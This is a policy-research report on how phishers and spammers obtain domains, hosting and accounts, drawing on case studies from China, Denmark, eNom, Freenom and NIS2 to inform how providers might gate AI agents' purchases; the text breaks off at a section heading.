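# Lessons from infrastructure abuse for gating AI agents' access to domains, hosting, cloud servers and payments

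## How abuse of internet infrastructure works and how it is measured

Infrastructure abuse is the use of ordinary internet services (domain names, web hosting, cloud servers, email and payment accounts) to defraud people or attack their computers. The best-studied form is phishing, in which a criminal copies a bank's or postal service's website, sends out links to the copy, and collects the passwords and card numbers that visitors enter. Spam, or unsolicited bulk email, often advertises counterfeit drugs, watches or software. Both rely on services that legitimate companies sell cheaply and in bulk, often without an employee reviewing the order. Providers have tried to keep criminals out with higher prices, identity checks, waiting periods and takedowns. AI agents now shop for the same services. These are systems built on an AI model that take actions such as opening accounts or buying services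 with little step-by-step human direction. The effect of the earlier barriers on human criminals is the closest available evidence for deciding what agents should be able to obtain.

### What an attacker has to acquire

A website needs a name and a server that the name points to. Each top-level domain (the ending of the name, such as .com, .top or .dk) has a registry that runs it and sets its terms. Registrars such as GoDaddy or Namecheap sell individual names to customers. ICANN, which oversees "generic" endings like .com and .top, binds their registries and registrars by contract, while country endings like .dk and .cn follow local rules. Hosting companies rent out servers. Many hosts and cloud companies also offer free hosting or computing, either permanently (a free tier) or for a limited time (a trial). Free hosts often include a name under their own domain, so the customer doesn't need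 to buy one.

*Click Trajectories*, by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, traced spam from the advertised link to the delivery of the goods. The researchers collected nearly a billion advertised links over three months of 2010 and made more than 100 purchases from the shops behind them. One email for Viagra, sent by a network of hijacked computers, led to a nine-day-old .ru domain name. A machine in China translated the name into an address, a machine in Brazil served the shop, and the payment page came from Turkey. The buyer's money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived from India ten days later. The shop needed every one of those pieces, and the study examined which had plentiful, cheap replacements and which had few.

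A phisher needs less than a criminal who sells goods, since there is nothing to ship, but still needs everything from a domain name and a server to a way of turning stolen logins into cash. Few criminals build all of this themselves. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, describes a market where they buy the parts separately. In its example, a seller of fake handbags on Twitter buys accounts in bulk from a specialist, who pays others to get through the sign-up checks. Passing an identity check therefore has a market price, and a criminal who cannot pass one can often buy an account from someone who has.

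### Why the buying never stops

When security firms identify a harmful site, they add its name or address to blocklists, which browsers, email services and internet providers use to keep users away. The registrar or host may then take the site down. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tracked a year of traffic to pages imitating one large financial company. The average attack lasted 21 hours from first victim to last. Detection came about nine hours in, and browser warnings took another seven hours to reach full effect. *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) checked 286,237 reported phishing addresses every half hour and found that the median site stayed online for 5.46 hours after detection. The mean was 54 hours because a minority lasted for weeks.

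Phishers must keep buying new domain names to stay in business, and sales records show this pattern. Interisle (2026), a consultancy that tracks cybercrime, estimates that malicious actors bought 10 to 20% of all new generic domain names in 2025. It found that only about one in 200 names under .bond was renewed that year. Buyers also registered much of the sequence from 00001.loan to 99999.loan, which are unlikely names for a lasting business. Most of these apparently went to a single criminal hosting network called FUNNULL.

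Published lifetimes for malicious domains vary a good deal, mostly because studies measure them differently. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of roughly an hour between blocklisting and suspension, but it covers only domains that a registrar or registry suspended within a month. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 11.5 days, based on the date a name dropped out of the registry's published files.

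### The attacker's sum

Spam continues, as Levchenko and colleagues put it, for as long as it brings in more than it costs. The same test applies to each thing an attacker acquires. A domain, server or account is worth having while

expected take before suspension > price + verification cost + labour

The expected take is what the attacker earns per hour multiplied by the number of hours the resource is likely to survive, although the early hours matter most for phishing. Verification cost covers getting past the provider's checks, including the price of an account bought from someone who has already passed them. Labour is the time spent signing up and configuring the resource.

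Suppose registrar A is the cheapest seller, registrar B is the next cheapest, and A then introduces an identity check.

| Cost to the attacker per name (invented figures) | A before the check | A after the check | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $2 | $2 | $4 |
| Verification | $0 | $30 | $1 |
| Labour | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Total | $3 | $33 | $6 |

Suppose phishers buy 1,000 names a month from registrar A at $3 each. They expect to earn $20 from each of 800 names and $5 from each of the other 200. The check raises their cost at A to $33 a name, so they all stop buying there. The buyers of the 800 move to registrar B, where a name costs $6, so the check adds only $3 to their cost per name instead of $30. The buyers of the 200 give up, because $6 is more than they expect to earn. Measured at A alone, abuse falls from 1,000 names a month to none, but across both registrars it falls by only a fifth.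 If B adds the same check, and no other seller or method costs less than $20 a name, the buyers of the remaining 800 give up too.

A barrier at one provider therefore raises an abuser's costs by either the cost of getting past it or the extra cost of switching to the next cheapest substitute, whichever is smaller. The substitute can be another registrar, a free hosting account or a hacked website.

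### Types of friction

Friction is the money, time, effort or exposure that a provider requires of a customer before granting access to a resource. Price is the most obvious kind. Nearly half of the 14,474 malicious domains that Nosyk and colleagues examined were on sale for $2 or less, though a few cost more than $50. The researchers suspect that price matters less to buyers with stolen cards. Interisle doubts that stolen cards are the usual means of payment, because registrars would then be losing money on reversed charges and cancelling far more new names for refunds than they do.

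Identity-based friction means checks on who the customer is, from a confirmed phone number up to a government ID. The fuller versions are called know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a term from banking. A customer usually passes these checks once per account, so their cost is spread over every domain name the account buys. If an account buys 300 names, a $30 check adds only ten cents to the cost of each. Activity-based friction reduces this spreading by limiting what an account can buy based on its age, its payment history and the complaints against it. If a new account can buy only three names, the same $30 check adds $10 to the cost of each.

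Takedown reduces what abusers earn from a resource by shortening the time they can use it. This protects people who would have become victims later, but it seems to be a weak deterrent. Nosyk and colleagues found that the speed of suspension was almost unrelated to how many malicious domains a registrar attracted, probably because a cheap domain can earn back its price in an hour online.

Interisle argues that a registrar may rationally tolerate abusive customers when keeping their domain names registered costs little and deterring them would cost more or drive away better customers. The victims, who are not party to the sale, bear the losses.

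### How researchers count abuse

Nearly all the evidence starts from blocklists. Researchers collect the listed addresses, reduce them to domain names, remove duplicates and look up when and where each name was sold. They then have to separate maliciously registered domains, which someone bought to abuse, from legitimate sites that someone hacked. A registrar can suspend a maliciously registered domain and harm only the criminal, but suspending a hacked one takes an innocent owner's website and email offline, so the host or the site's operator is responsible for cleaning it up. Checks at the point of sale also can't prevent the hacking of a site that already exists.

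No register of criminal purchases exists, so researchers have to infer whether a domain was bought for abuse. Interisle treats a domain as malicious if it reached a blocklist within 90 days of registration, since hackers seldom compromise a site that new. It also looks for strings such as "login" or a bank's name, and for batches of similar names bought minutes apart. Nosyk and colleagues require both blocklisting within 90 days of registration and suspension within a month of listing, which cuts 108,000 blocklisted domains to 28,000. Lim and colleagues use no age limit. They flag names that contain or imitate a brand, names that look random and names bought in batches, and so classify 66.1% of their phishing domains as malicious. They count a name as random if it contains no English word, which could easily misclassify the hacked site of a legitimate Polish business. The share of abused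 domains classified as malicious therefore ranges from about a quarter in one study to two thirds in another, and much of the gap comes from the different rules.

Abuse counts also need a denominator. In Interisle's figures for 2025, GoDaddy sold 586,799 names that later proved malicious, or 4.7% of its new registrations, while the registrar NICENIC sold 157,970, or 87.6% of its new registrations. More of the harm came from names GoDaddy sold, but the rate is a better guide to how a company does business. The rate also depends on the base used. The 1.9 million malicious names bought under .com in 2025 were 4.9% of that year's new .com names but only about 1.2% of all .com names in existence. New sales are the fairer base for judging a barrier at the point of sale, because criminals hardly ever renew.

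### What the counts miss

Blocklists are incomplete. In 2025 the FBI published more than 332,000 domains it had traced to FUNNULL, and only 56.6% of them appeared on the lists that Interisle monitors, either before or after the FBI's release. Any single list catches less. Google Safe Browsing, which the Chrome, Safari and Firefox browsers use, flagged 18.4% of the phishing addresses in the data of Lee and colleagues. Totals therefore depend heavily on how many lists a researcher buys. For November 2025 Interisle counted 299,369 phishing domains, while the NetBeacon Institute, which publishes its own abuse statistics from fewer sources, counted 28,076. Interisle's sponsors include Spamhaus and SURBL, the compilers of its two largest lists, though it says they had no influence on the findings. It is safer to follow a trend within one publisher's series than to compare figures from different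 publishers, which is close to meaningless.

The gaps are also systematic. Many lists draw on trap mailboxes that exist only to receive spam, and Chachra (2014) showed that these miss domains advertised only to real people or outside email. Some of those domains were lucrative, earning around $1,900 each. Criminals also "age" domains by leaving them idle for months so that they look established, and a domain left unused for more than 90 days can fall outside the age test for malicious registration.

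Free hosting is a larger gap in these measurements. Interisle counts a free host's domain once, however many phishing sites its customers run under it. Lim and colleagues and Nosyk and colleagues exclude such hosts from their data. If phishers switched from buying domains to using free hosts, all three methods would show an improvement. One way to measure abuse on free hosts is to track individual web addresses. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022) checked them every ten minutes to measure what share blocklists and hosts caught within a week, and how quickly.

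Even a perfect count of domains would be a poor measure of harm. In the traffic that Oest and colleagues recorded, the largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of the victims. Some campaigns ran for as long as nine months on a single hacked domain and deceived tens of thousands of people, but each would add only one to a count of domains.

### Reduction and displacement

Abuse is reduced when less of it happens overall, and displaced when it moves to another provider or method. The registrars in the worked example produced some of each, and A could not have distinguished them using only its own records. Telling them apart requires counting abuse at the likely substitutes too, over the same months and with the same lists. This is harder because abuse can move quickly. Interisle notes that surges at one registrar or domain ending often last less than four months before moving on.

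A fall in abuse at one provider is best treated as an upper limit on the overall reduction until someone has checked whether the abuse moved to other providers. Evidence of such a move can easily mislead, as the end of free domain names shows. Freenom, which gave away names under .tk and several other endings, stopped in early 2023. Lim and colleagues count 10,931 maliciously registered .tk domains in 2022 and 52 in the first ten months of 2024. Over 2023 and 2024, the count for .cn rose from 2,045 to 7,060, which they interpret as attackers adapting. But they also count 9,234 malicious .cn domains in 2022, when .tk names were still free. The collapse at .tk is beyond doubt, but the rise at .cn could be ordinary variation, so the evidence that attackers moved there is weak.

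### Agents and the people behind them

An AI agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it works. The agent asks a provider for a capability, a specific power over a real resource, such as registering a domain, sending email or renting a server. The agent's account has an accountability level, which is how firmly the provider can tie that account to someone it can reach, charge, exclude or hold liable.

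Registrars and cloud companies have sold to software for years through APIs, interfaces that a program uses in place of a web page, and they have never been able to tell whether a buyer is legitimate from how it fills in a form. An agent that requests a server makes the same request whether its principal runs a bakery or a phishing ring, and it may not have the information to tell which. The agent also reduces the labour both principals need, which is one of an attacker's costs. Closing the agent's account hurts the principal only if opening another is difficult or expensive. The provider therefore still has to work out whom it is serving, now with an agent between it and the principal.

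## Identity checks on domain buyers in China and Denmark

China's domain registry began asking buyers for proof of identity in December 2009, and Denmark's began in November 2017. Both changes were abrupt enough that researchers can compare abuse before and after.

### China's 2009 rules and the move to .ru

For much of 2007 and 2008, the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs .cn, sold domain names for one yuan, or about $0.10 to $0.15, and required very little paperwork. Spammers treated the names as disposable and replaced them as fast as they were added to blocklists. Gary Warner, a computer forensics researcher, told the security news site Krebs on Security (2010) that a single buyer typically registered hundreds or thousands of spam domains a day.

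On 11 December 2009 CNNIC announced new rules, which took effect three days later. Buyers had to submit written forms with a business licence and an identity card, which shut out private individuals. CNNIC also restricted customers of registrars outside China. The lowest price for a domain rose to 69 yuan, about $10.

*On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) measured what spammers did next. The researchers combined three feeds of spam from mid-November 2009 to mid-March 2010. Two feeds captured all mail sent to domains that nobody used for email, and the third came from trap mailboxes on working domains. The researchers recorded the ending of each domain advertised in the messages or listed on the URIBL blocklist. To find out when spammers had bought the names, they used a commercial archive of registration dates. The archive limited how many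 names they could query, so they looked up a random sample of 1,000.

Spammers almost stopped registering new .cn names within days of the announcement. Those in these feeds had rarely bought .ru names before, but they immediately bought a burst of them. From mid-January they were registering .ru names at the rate they had once registered .cn names. Their purchases under .com, .net and .org held steady.

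Spammers kept advertising .cn names for six weeks after the rules took effect, then switched to .ru within one week in late January. Liu and colleagues infer that the spammers were using up a stockpile, since the rules did not disable names already sold. Anyone who had looked only at spam up to New Year would have concluded that the rules had failed.

The exact timing is less certain than the overall pattern. The curves are seven-day averages of a sample of 1,000 names over four and a half months, or about seven names a day. Much of the fall in .cn registrations seems to have come before the announcement, and the researchers wondered whether some buyers had inside knowledge. Smoothing might account for part of that early fall. The evidence for the move to .ru is much stronger, because the move also appears in the full spam feeds and on the blocklist, neither of which depends on the sample.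 Krebs on Security reported the same shift from two other collections of spam. One of them included more than 1,870 newly registered pharmacy domains from a single day in March 2010, of which 1,366 were under .ru, 491 under .com and 18 under .cn.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the rules displaced spam without reducing its total volume, but they give no message counts to support this. Their graphs show distinct domains, and a network of hijacked computers was flooding the feeds at the time with invented .com names to confuse blocklists. Still, .ru registrations rose to the level that .cn had lost, so a large overall reduction seems unlikely. Spammers avoided both the paperwork and the $10 price by switching to .ru, which took some effort and cost them only the difference between the old .cn price and the .ru price.

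The price and the paperwork requirements changed together, so this case can't show what the identity check would have done alone. The daily bill for someone buying 1,000 names a day would have risen from at most $150 to around $10,000. That increase alone might have driven them out. Liu and colleagues read the episode as evidence that spammers are sensitive to price, and they describe .ru as the next cheapest domain ending. But a ban on individuals would have excluded many of the same buyers at any price.

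Russia then announced a similar rule. From 1 April 2010, applicants for .ru names would have to provide a copy of a passport or company registration papers. Warner looked forward to spammers leaving .ru too. The rule did not keep all of them out, since the Viagra shop that Levchenko and colleagues traced later that year used a .ru name only nine days old. But this one case doesn't show how much spam still used .ru names.

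### eNom's pharmacy takedowns

The same paper also covers a case in which a registrar suspended names that spammers already owned. In September 2010 eNom, which then had over 8% of the domain market, agreed to let LegitScript, a company that vets online pharmacies, help identify customers who were running illegal ones. Liu and colleagues had a list of 14,286 .com domains that led to online pharmacies and had been advertised by spammers between 20 September and 31 October. Of these, 1,223 were registered through eNom.

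By late January 2011 eNom had suspended 825 of the 1,223, or 67%. Another 190 were still active, 57 no longer appeared in the .com registry's published file, and 151 had moved to other registrars. Of those 151, 100 belonged to one pharmacy sales network and went to the same registrar over three days in late October. The researchers suspect that the network was moving its names before eNom could suspend them. They also think spammers moved only the names they had put work into, for example by raising their search rankings, and abandoned the rest.

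The 67% probably overstates the agreement's effect. At other registrars, 47% of the pharmacy names also disappeared from the .com file before they were due to expire. The comparable figure at eNom, adding the 57 to the 825, is 72%, so the agreement may account for about 25 percentage points. The suspensions were also slow. Most came on 22 December, more than seven weeks after the researchers stopped collecting the spam. An earlier study of one spam network had put the average life of an advertised domain at under six days, so many of the suspended names had probably already earned all they ever would. eNom also had only 9% of the pharmacy names to begin with.

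Liu and colleagues argue that a higher minimum price for domains worldwide would slow spammers down, though every other buyer would also pay more, and that a price rise at one registry would have little effect. They think takedowns can work if they happen faster than spammers use up the names, but are unlikely to reduce spam while many registrars don't take part.

### Denmark's check and the scam shops

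In 2017 the .dk registry, Punktum dk, had a growing problem with scam shops, which sell counterfeit branded goods or exist only to collect card details. According to its *We work for safety on the internet*, from that November it required Danish buyers to log in with the national electronic ID (then NemID, now MitID), then looked them up in the state's population or company register. It assessed the risk of buyers abroad and required identity documents only from those who looked risky. The registry also publishes who holds each domain, except for people with name and address protection.

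DIFO, the organisation behind the .dk registry, reports in *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down* that it closed the domains of more than 3,000 suspected scam shops whose owners could not or would not identify themselves. A study in March 2018 found 475 suspected scam shops still open. After DIFO tightened the check on foreign customers again, about 50 were left, or 0.12% of all .dk shops.

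DIFO commissioned the study from the Danish company EIT DK and Henrik Bjørner, so the registry was in effect paying for a review of its own policy. The study looked for domains suspected of infringing intellectual property, so it may have missed shops that sold nothing counterfeit and simply kept the money. Still, counting error is unlikely to explain a fall from thousands of shops to about 50, and it is fairly clear that the number fell because owners failed the check and lost their domains. The drop from 475 to 50 is perhaps the most useful figure, because it followed a stricter check specifically for foreign customers. Many of the shops that survived the first round had presumably passed the risk assessment.

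Neither account of Denmark's identity check mentions a price rise, so .dk is a better test of such checks than .cn, where the price also rose. Denmark also checked the holders of names already registered, so scammers could not avoid the check by using names they had bought earlier.

Nobody measured where the scam shops went after the closures. EIT DK's analysis also covered the whole Swedish .se zone and parts of others, but DIFO and Punktum dk give figures only for .dk. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022), by Bayer and colleagues for the European Commission, names .dk as an example of a registry whose checks may lead criminals to choose another domain ending, though it describes its evidence for this as anecdotal. The figure of more than 3,000 closures is therefore an upper limit on how many scam shops the check put out of business.

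Scammers may still lose victims by leaving a national ending. Moura's *ccTLD Phishing Characterisation* summarises a study of more than 28,000 phishing domains under the Dutch, Belgian and Irish endings. Under the Dutch and Belgian endings, phishers who imitated a national company, such as a local bank, tended to register new names. Moura and his co-authors suggest they did this because a familiar ending and words in the victims' own language fool them more easily. Phishers who imitated foreign companies mostly used older sites that they had probably hacked, and didn't seem to care about the ending. If Danish shoppers trust .dk in the same way, a scam shop that moves to .top will attract fewer of them.

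Ireland's registry sells only to people and businesses with a link to the country. Moura reports that this rule largely prevents phishing from newly registered .ie names but doesn't stop phishing from hacked sites. Older and probably hacked domains made up about 80% of the phishing domains across the three endings.

### The Danish procedure in 2026

Denmark's registry, Punktum dk, sends every new Danish buyer a link to log in with MitID within 30 days, according to its *Data and ID verification of registrants*. A risk engine assesses buyers from abroad. Those it flags have 25 days to send a photo ID, proof of address and a selfie, or, for a company, two official documents and proof of address. Other foreign buyers only have to confirm an email address. If a buyer misses the deadline, the registry suspends their names for 30 days, then cancels them unless the buyer has completed the check.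 If it rejects a buyer's documents, it suspends the names at once. The registry does the checking itself unless a registrar chooses to take over some or all of it. From January 2026, changing the contact details on an existing name can also trigger an identity check, according to *DK NIS2*, a notice from the domain wholesaler OpenSRS.

A name can therefore work for up to a month before its owner has proved anything beyond access to an inbox. The average phishing attack that Oest and colleagues recorded lasted 21 hours, so a phisher who doesn't mind losing the name can ignore the deadline. A scam shop usually needs longer to find customers, which may be why the registry's best results concern shops. Punktum dk plans to cut the deadline to ten days or fewer for names that attract a complaint or appear in its abuse monitoring.

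Punktum dk's *dk a secure domain* reports that in 2025 the registry contacted 953 holders about suspected or confirmed abuse, out of roughly 1.3 million names. The registry received 120 complaints and suspended 12 names as a result, nine of them for inaccurate contact details. The report adds that only seven of the 3,578 domains that Danish telecom companies block under court orders are .dk names. This is limited evidence of low abuse, because nearly all of those orders concern intellectual property or gambling and only four fall under security. The count of 953 holders is more informative, though it presumably includes owners whose sites had been hacked.

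Little of this can confidently be credited to electronic ID. DNS Research Federation's *Habits of excellence* (2023) compared how often names under each ending appeared on lists of phishing, spam and malware (harmful software) during 2022. ICANN's business and intellectual property groups, which have an interest in accurate ownership records, commissioned it. The rate for .dk was 0.02%, against a world average of 0.22%. But .de, .nl and the Czech .cz were all at 0.03%, and the study does not list any of them as using electronic ID. The .eu registry did use it, and its rate of 0.07% was slightly above the EU average of 0.06%. The study concluded that it was too early to say how much electronic ID reduces abuse. Based on the difference between .dk and .de, it could prevent at most about one abused name per 10,000 registered. These lists don't set out to count counterfeit shops, so the comparison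 doesn't contradict DIFO's results.

### Why .cn is heavily abused again

China still requires domain buyers to prove their identity. Alibaba Cloud's *Real-name verification for .cn domain names* states that customers must verify their identity after registering a name, and CNNIC's *域名迁移技术指导手册*, a December 2025 guide to moving a website to .cn, includes the same step. For a while, CNNIC could present the outcome as a success. An undated statement on its website puts .cn's share of all phishing sites at 0.29%.

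That figure is now badly out of date. *Phishing Activity*, from Interisle's Cybercrime Information Center, counts 167,651 phishing domains under .cn in the year to April 2026, four times as many as the year before. Only .com and .top had more. The rates in the Center's *Phishing Activity in Top-level Domains (TLDs)* put that rank in proportion.

| Ending | Phishing domains, year to April 2026 | Per 10,000 names | Maliciously registered | Per 10,000 names |
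|---|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 869,180 | 53.7 | 577,821 | 35.7 |
| .cn | 167,651 | 135.7 | 65,939 | 53.4 |
| .top | 375,514 | 596.1 | 297,486 | 472.2 |
| .xin | 35,077 | 5,910.0 | 33,541 | 5,651.2 |

The rate of malicious registration was higher in .cn than in .com, but far lower than in .top. The gap with .com depends on which count of .cn names is used. Interisle divides by 12.4 million, but Murphy (2026) reports in *China domains dip in 2026* that CNNIC itself counted about 20.8 million at the end of 2025. With CNNIC's count, the .cn rate falls to about 32 per 10,000, slightly below .com.

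The quarterly edition of Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* shows 118,765 maliciously registered .cn domains in May to July 2026, up from 27,136 in the previous three months. Even with CNNIC's larger count of .cn names as the denominator, that is about 57 per 10,000 names in one quarter, compared with 12 for .com.

Comparing China with Denmark is therefore fair. ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) makes the same comparison, noting that both registries verify identity, yet .dk reports little abuse while .cn is among the most abused. ICANN infers that the wider context and how well a registry implements its policy both matter, but it doesn't test either explanation. The INFERMAL study itself found that registration restrictions were associated with 63% fewer malicious domains, but this is an average and can hide differences as wide as the one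 between .dk and .cn.

Denmark's check may be harder to fool than China's, although China's is broader on paper. China's applies to every buyer, while many foreign buyers of .dk names only confirm an email address. Both countries let the buyer register first and prove identity afterwards. But logging in with MitID requires control of someone's electronic identity, which a copy of an identity card doesn't provide, and the Danish registry then compares the result with state records. The best evidence that such details matter comes from Denmark, where tightening the check on foreigners removed most of the shops that had survived the original version. It is much less clear how rigorously Chinese registrars examine what buyers send them.

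Criminals can also pass a well-run identity check by using someone else's identity. Moura mentions that attackers have used forged documents to register Irish domain names, and Nosyk and colleagues warn that if every registry verified identity, criminals might turn to identity theft or to hacking legitimate sites. China has 1.4 billion people whose papers might be stolen, borrowed or bought, compared with about six million in Denmark, and one verified identity can be used to register many domain names, which lowers the cost of each. Some recent phishers do seem to have had plenty of domain names. Duncan (2026), in *Japanese-Language Phishing Emails*, examined three messages that arrived over two days in February, imitating an airline, a courier and a gas company. They appeared to come from the same group but used six different .cn names, all apparently random letters. A plentiful supply of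 identities or a careless check would explain this equally well. Telling which is right would require checking whether the identities behind a sample of abusive .cn names belong to real people who don't know their identities were used.

The third candidate is enforcement after the sale. Punktum dk scans every .dk name daily against lists of reported abuse, contacts the holder and the hosting company when it finds a match, and demands full identification from any holder it hasn't yet verified. But CNNIC also describes daily monitoring and a system for dealing with malicious names, so any difference must lie in how quickly and how often each registry acts. Comparable figures on both would be more useful than policy statements.

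CNNIC's *Announcement on Further Enhancing the Security Protection Services* (2026) introduced free privacy protection for .cn holders from 10 April 2026, whereas Denmark publishes most holders' names. The change may have contributed to the summer surge in malicious .cn registrations, which came straight after it. But those registrations had already more than quadrupled over the year to April, and malicious registrations also more than tripled that summer under .icu, where CNNIC's change did not apply.

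China required identity checks before and throughout this surge, so the requirement alone can't explain it. Something else must have changed, such as the price of .cn names, the diligence of one or two registrars, or the arrival of a large new buyer. The quality of the checks is the best-supported explanation for the lasting gap with Denmark, though most of the evidence comes from Denmark. Part of the gap has other causes, since Denmark's neighbours have almost as little abuse with lighter checks.

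### Article 28 of the NIS2 directive

The European Union is extending a much lighter version of the Danish approach to all its members. In 2018, its privacy law, the GDPR, led registrars around the world to remove owners' details from WHOIS, the public directory of domain holders. No EU law then required registrars to collect or verify those details. Article 28 of NIS2, a 2022 cybersecurity directive, now requires registries and registrars to keep accurate and complete records of who holds each name, verify them and make some of them public. The aim, according to CircleID's *Article 28 of the NIS2 Directive and the DNS Industry* (2023), is to help prevent, detect and respond to abuse.

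The legal requirement for verification can be minimal. The Danish order implementing the article took effect on 1 January 2026 and, according to Punktum dk's summary for registrars, requires them to confirm either an email address or a phone number. They should do this before the name goes live, but if that isn't technically possible, they may activate the name for up to 72 hours first. The registry added the MitID and selfie checks itself. In the Netherlands, SIDN's *NIS2 and domain names*, a personal view published by the .nl registry, favours starting with email checks and adding electronic ID only if abuse data show that email is too weak a deterrent.

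Some companies have gone further. Webhosting.today's *NIS2 is reshaping hosting whether you are ready or not* (2026) reports that the German registrar and host IONOS made the registration data of all its business customers public in March 2026, and withdrew its WHOIS privacy option for every domain ending it sells. Hetzner, which rents out servers, brought in an outside company to verify the identity of new customers. A check on server customers also applies to people who bought their domain name elsewhere.

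There is no good measurement yet of Article 28's effect on abuse. EU governments had until October 2024 to pass their own laws, and many were late. Germany's came into force on 6 December 2025, and the .de registry's new rules followed on 14 April 2026, according to the registrar INWX's guide, *NIS2 Directive*. Austria's took effect only on 1 October 2026, according to nic.at's *NIS2 and NISG2026*. The DNS Research Federation found a correlation between checks on ownership data and low abuse. Its data are from 2022, before any of these laws applied, so they are a baseline for a future study.

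In 2022 the EU's national domain endings had 15% of the world's domain names but only 3% of reported abuse, which left little to prevent there. A study of the identity checks would be more likely to find an effect at European registrars that also sell .com and other generic names. Because the national laws started on different dates, researchers could compare malicious registrations at German and Austrian registrars during the ten months when only Germany's law was in force. They would also need to monitor registrars with no European business, since phishers could avoid the new checks by buying .com names there.

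## Free domain names and free web hosting

Freenom gave away domain names for years, then stopped abruptly in early 2023. Phishers could still buy names elsewhere for a dollar or two, so the case shows what happens when free names disappear but cheap ones remain. Dozens of companies also still offered free websites.

### Freenom and Meta's lawsuit

Freenom ran five country-code domain endings: .tk (Tokelau), .ml (Mali), .ga (Gabon), .cf (Central African Republic) and .gq (Equatorial Guinea). Krebs on Security (2023) reported that the company reserved the right to take back a free name at any time and send its visitors to other sites, including adult ones. In Interisle's studies for 2021 and 2022, all five endings were among the ten that phishers abused most.

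Some of this abuse would have been easy to spot. In *Case study*, Piscitello, a partner at Interisle, describes more than 20,000 Freenom names, mostly under .ml, that phishers used on one hosting company's network around the end of 2022. The names consisted largely of long strings of digits, many in ascending order. Piscitello believes a single buyer registered them together, and argues that a basic check for names with too many digits would have stopped them.

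Meta sued Freenom in December 2022, withdrew the case after a court refused to keep it secret, and filed it again in March 2023. It accused Freenom of ignoring reports of phishing while making money from traffic to the abusive names. Freenom stopped accepting registrations around this time. Netcraft's *Cloudflare loses 22% of its domains in Freenom .tk shutdown* (2024) dates the halt to March, while the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Landscape Studies* (2025) puts it in January.

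The earlier date fits the counts better. According to gHacks' *Number of new country code phishing domains dropped significantly thanks to Meta* (2023), the monthly number of phishing domains under all country endings rose from about 52,000 in November 2022 to 72,000 in January. It then fell below 20,000 in February and to about 12,000 in April. Krebs on Security reported that Freenom's share fell from over 60% in November to under 15%.

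Together, these figures imply that phishers went from using more than 31,000 Freenom names a month to fewer than 2,000. Phishing under the other country endings also fell, from about 20,000 names to about 10,000, so those endings did not absorb Freenom's phishers in the first few months. The winter peak probably overstates normal activity, since it includes the batch of numbered names. But the fall at Freenom is well supported, because Netcraft, a separate security company, also saw cybercrime drop sharply under .ga and .ml. This second source is useful because Meta has since sponsored some of Interisle's research, which might raise doubts about Interisle findings that favour Meta's lawsuit.

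Freenom settled Meta's lawsuit in February 2024 for an undisclosed sum and announced that it was leaving the domain business (Murphy, 2024, *Freenom settles $500 million Meta lawsuit and will exit domain business*). A month later, Murphy reported Netcraft's finding that 12.6 million domains, or 98.7% of the previously working names under .tk, .cf and .gq, had stopped working (Murphy, 2024, *Freenom shuts down 12.6 million domains*). Phishers had been using tens of thousands of Freenom names a month, so many of the 12.6 million presumably belonged to people who had done nothing wrong. Domain Incite has since reported that Freenom is offering names again, this time for a fee.

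### Where the phishers went

The number of phishing domains across all endings dropped in February 2023. By January 2024 phishers seemed to have made up the loss, according to Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2024* (2024). In the year to April 2024 they used 1,117,670 domains, only 1% fewer than the year before.

Most of the replacements were probably cheap names under newer generic endings such as .top, .lol and .sbs. These endings' share of phishing domains rose from 25% to 42%, or from roughly 280,000 names to 470,000. Interisle compared prices for 35 generic endings and found that 27 sold names for less than $2. The timing and size of the increase suggest that many phishers who had used free names were willing to pay a dollar or two, though nobody tracked individual phishers from one ending to another.

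The number of phishing attacks is harder to interpret. Interisle counts each phishing site aimed at a particular brand as one attack, and attacks grew by 65% in the year to April 2023 but by only 3% in the following year. Interisle lists Freenom's closure as one possible reason for the slowdown, along with police action and changes in what its sources reported. The closure may have prevented a lot of phishing if attacks would otherwise have kept growing at their earlier pace. But growth stayed at 3% for another year, long after phishers had found replacement names, so something else was probably keeping growth low.

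Interisle also thinks some of Freenom's phishers moved to free hosting, where phishing attacks rose by 51% in the year to April 2024. The evidence for this is weaker, because the increase came entirely from Google's services, and phishing on the other free hosts combined fell by about 8%. Phishing on free hosts had also more than doubled the year before, and Freenom was still giving away domain names for most of that year.

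Meta had sued another large registrar, Namecheap, in 2020, and they settled in April 2022. The number of new phishing domains at Namecheap fell by more than half in the following quarter. Krebs on Security concluded that neither lawsuit had much effect on the overall amount of phishing, because phishers tend to use whichever registrar is cheapest and least demanding.

### Why phishers use free websites

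A customer who signs up for Cloudflare's free hosting can choose an unused name such as example.pages.dev and publish a site there within minutes. The name is a subdomain of pages.dev, which Cloudflare owns. Interisle calls companies that offer such names "subdomain providers". They include website builders such as Weebly, code hosts such as GitHub, and a few services such as Duck DNS that supply only the name.

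A phisher who loses a free page only has to do the work of making another. Some phishing kits (ready-made software for running phishing sites) reduce that work by signing up for subdomains automatically. Website builders also provide templates and handle the data that visitors enter, which spares a phisher most of the technical work.

Free pages also inherit the host's reputation. Strutt and Piscitello (2026), in *Phishing Landscape 2026*, point out that many companies' security systems trust addresses under familiar domains such as windows.net. In a sample of 4,656 phishing pages on free website builders, the median domain age was 13.7 years, because the age recorded was the host's. The median for the same number of ordinary phishing sites was 71 days. Security tools often treat new domains as suspicious, so the host's older domain makes a free phishing page look safer than it is.

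A phishing page on a free web host also uses the host's security certificate, so the browser shows an encrypted connection. One phishing page on Google Sites, for example, had the same certificate as YouTube. Security firms watch public logs of new certificates to find phishing sites early, but a page that shares an existing certificate doesn't create a new entry in those logs.

Blocking is also harder, because a browser or registrar that blocked all of pages.dev would cut off every innocent customer along with the phisher. Blocklists therefore have to find each page separately, and only the host can take a single page down.

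### How long free phishing pages survive

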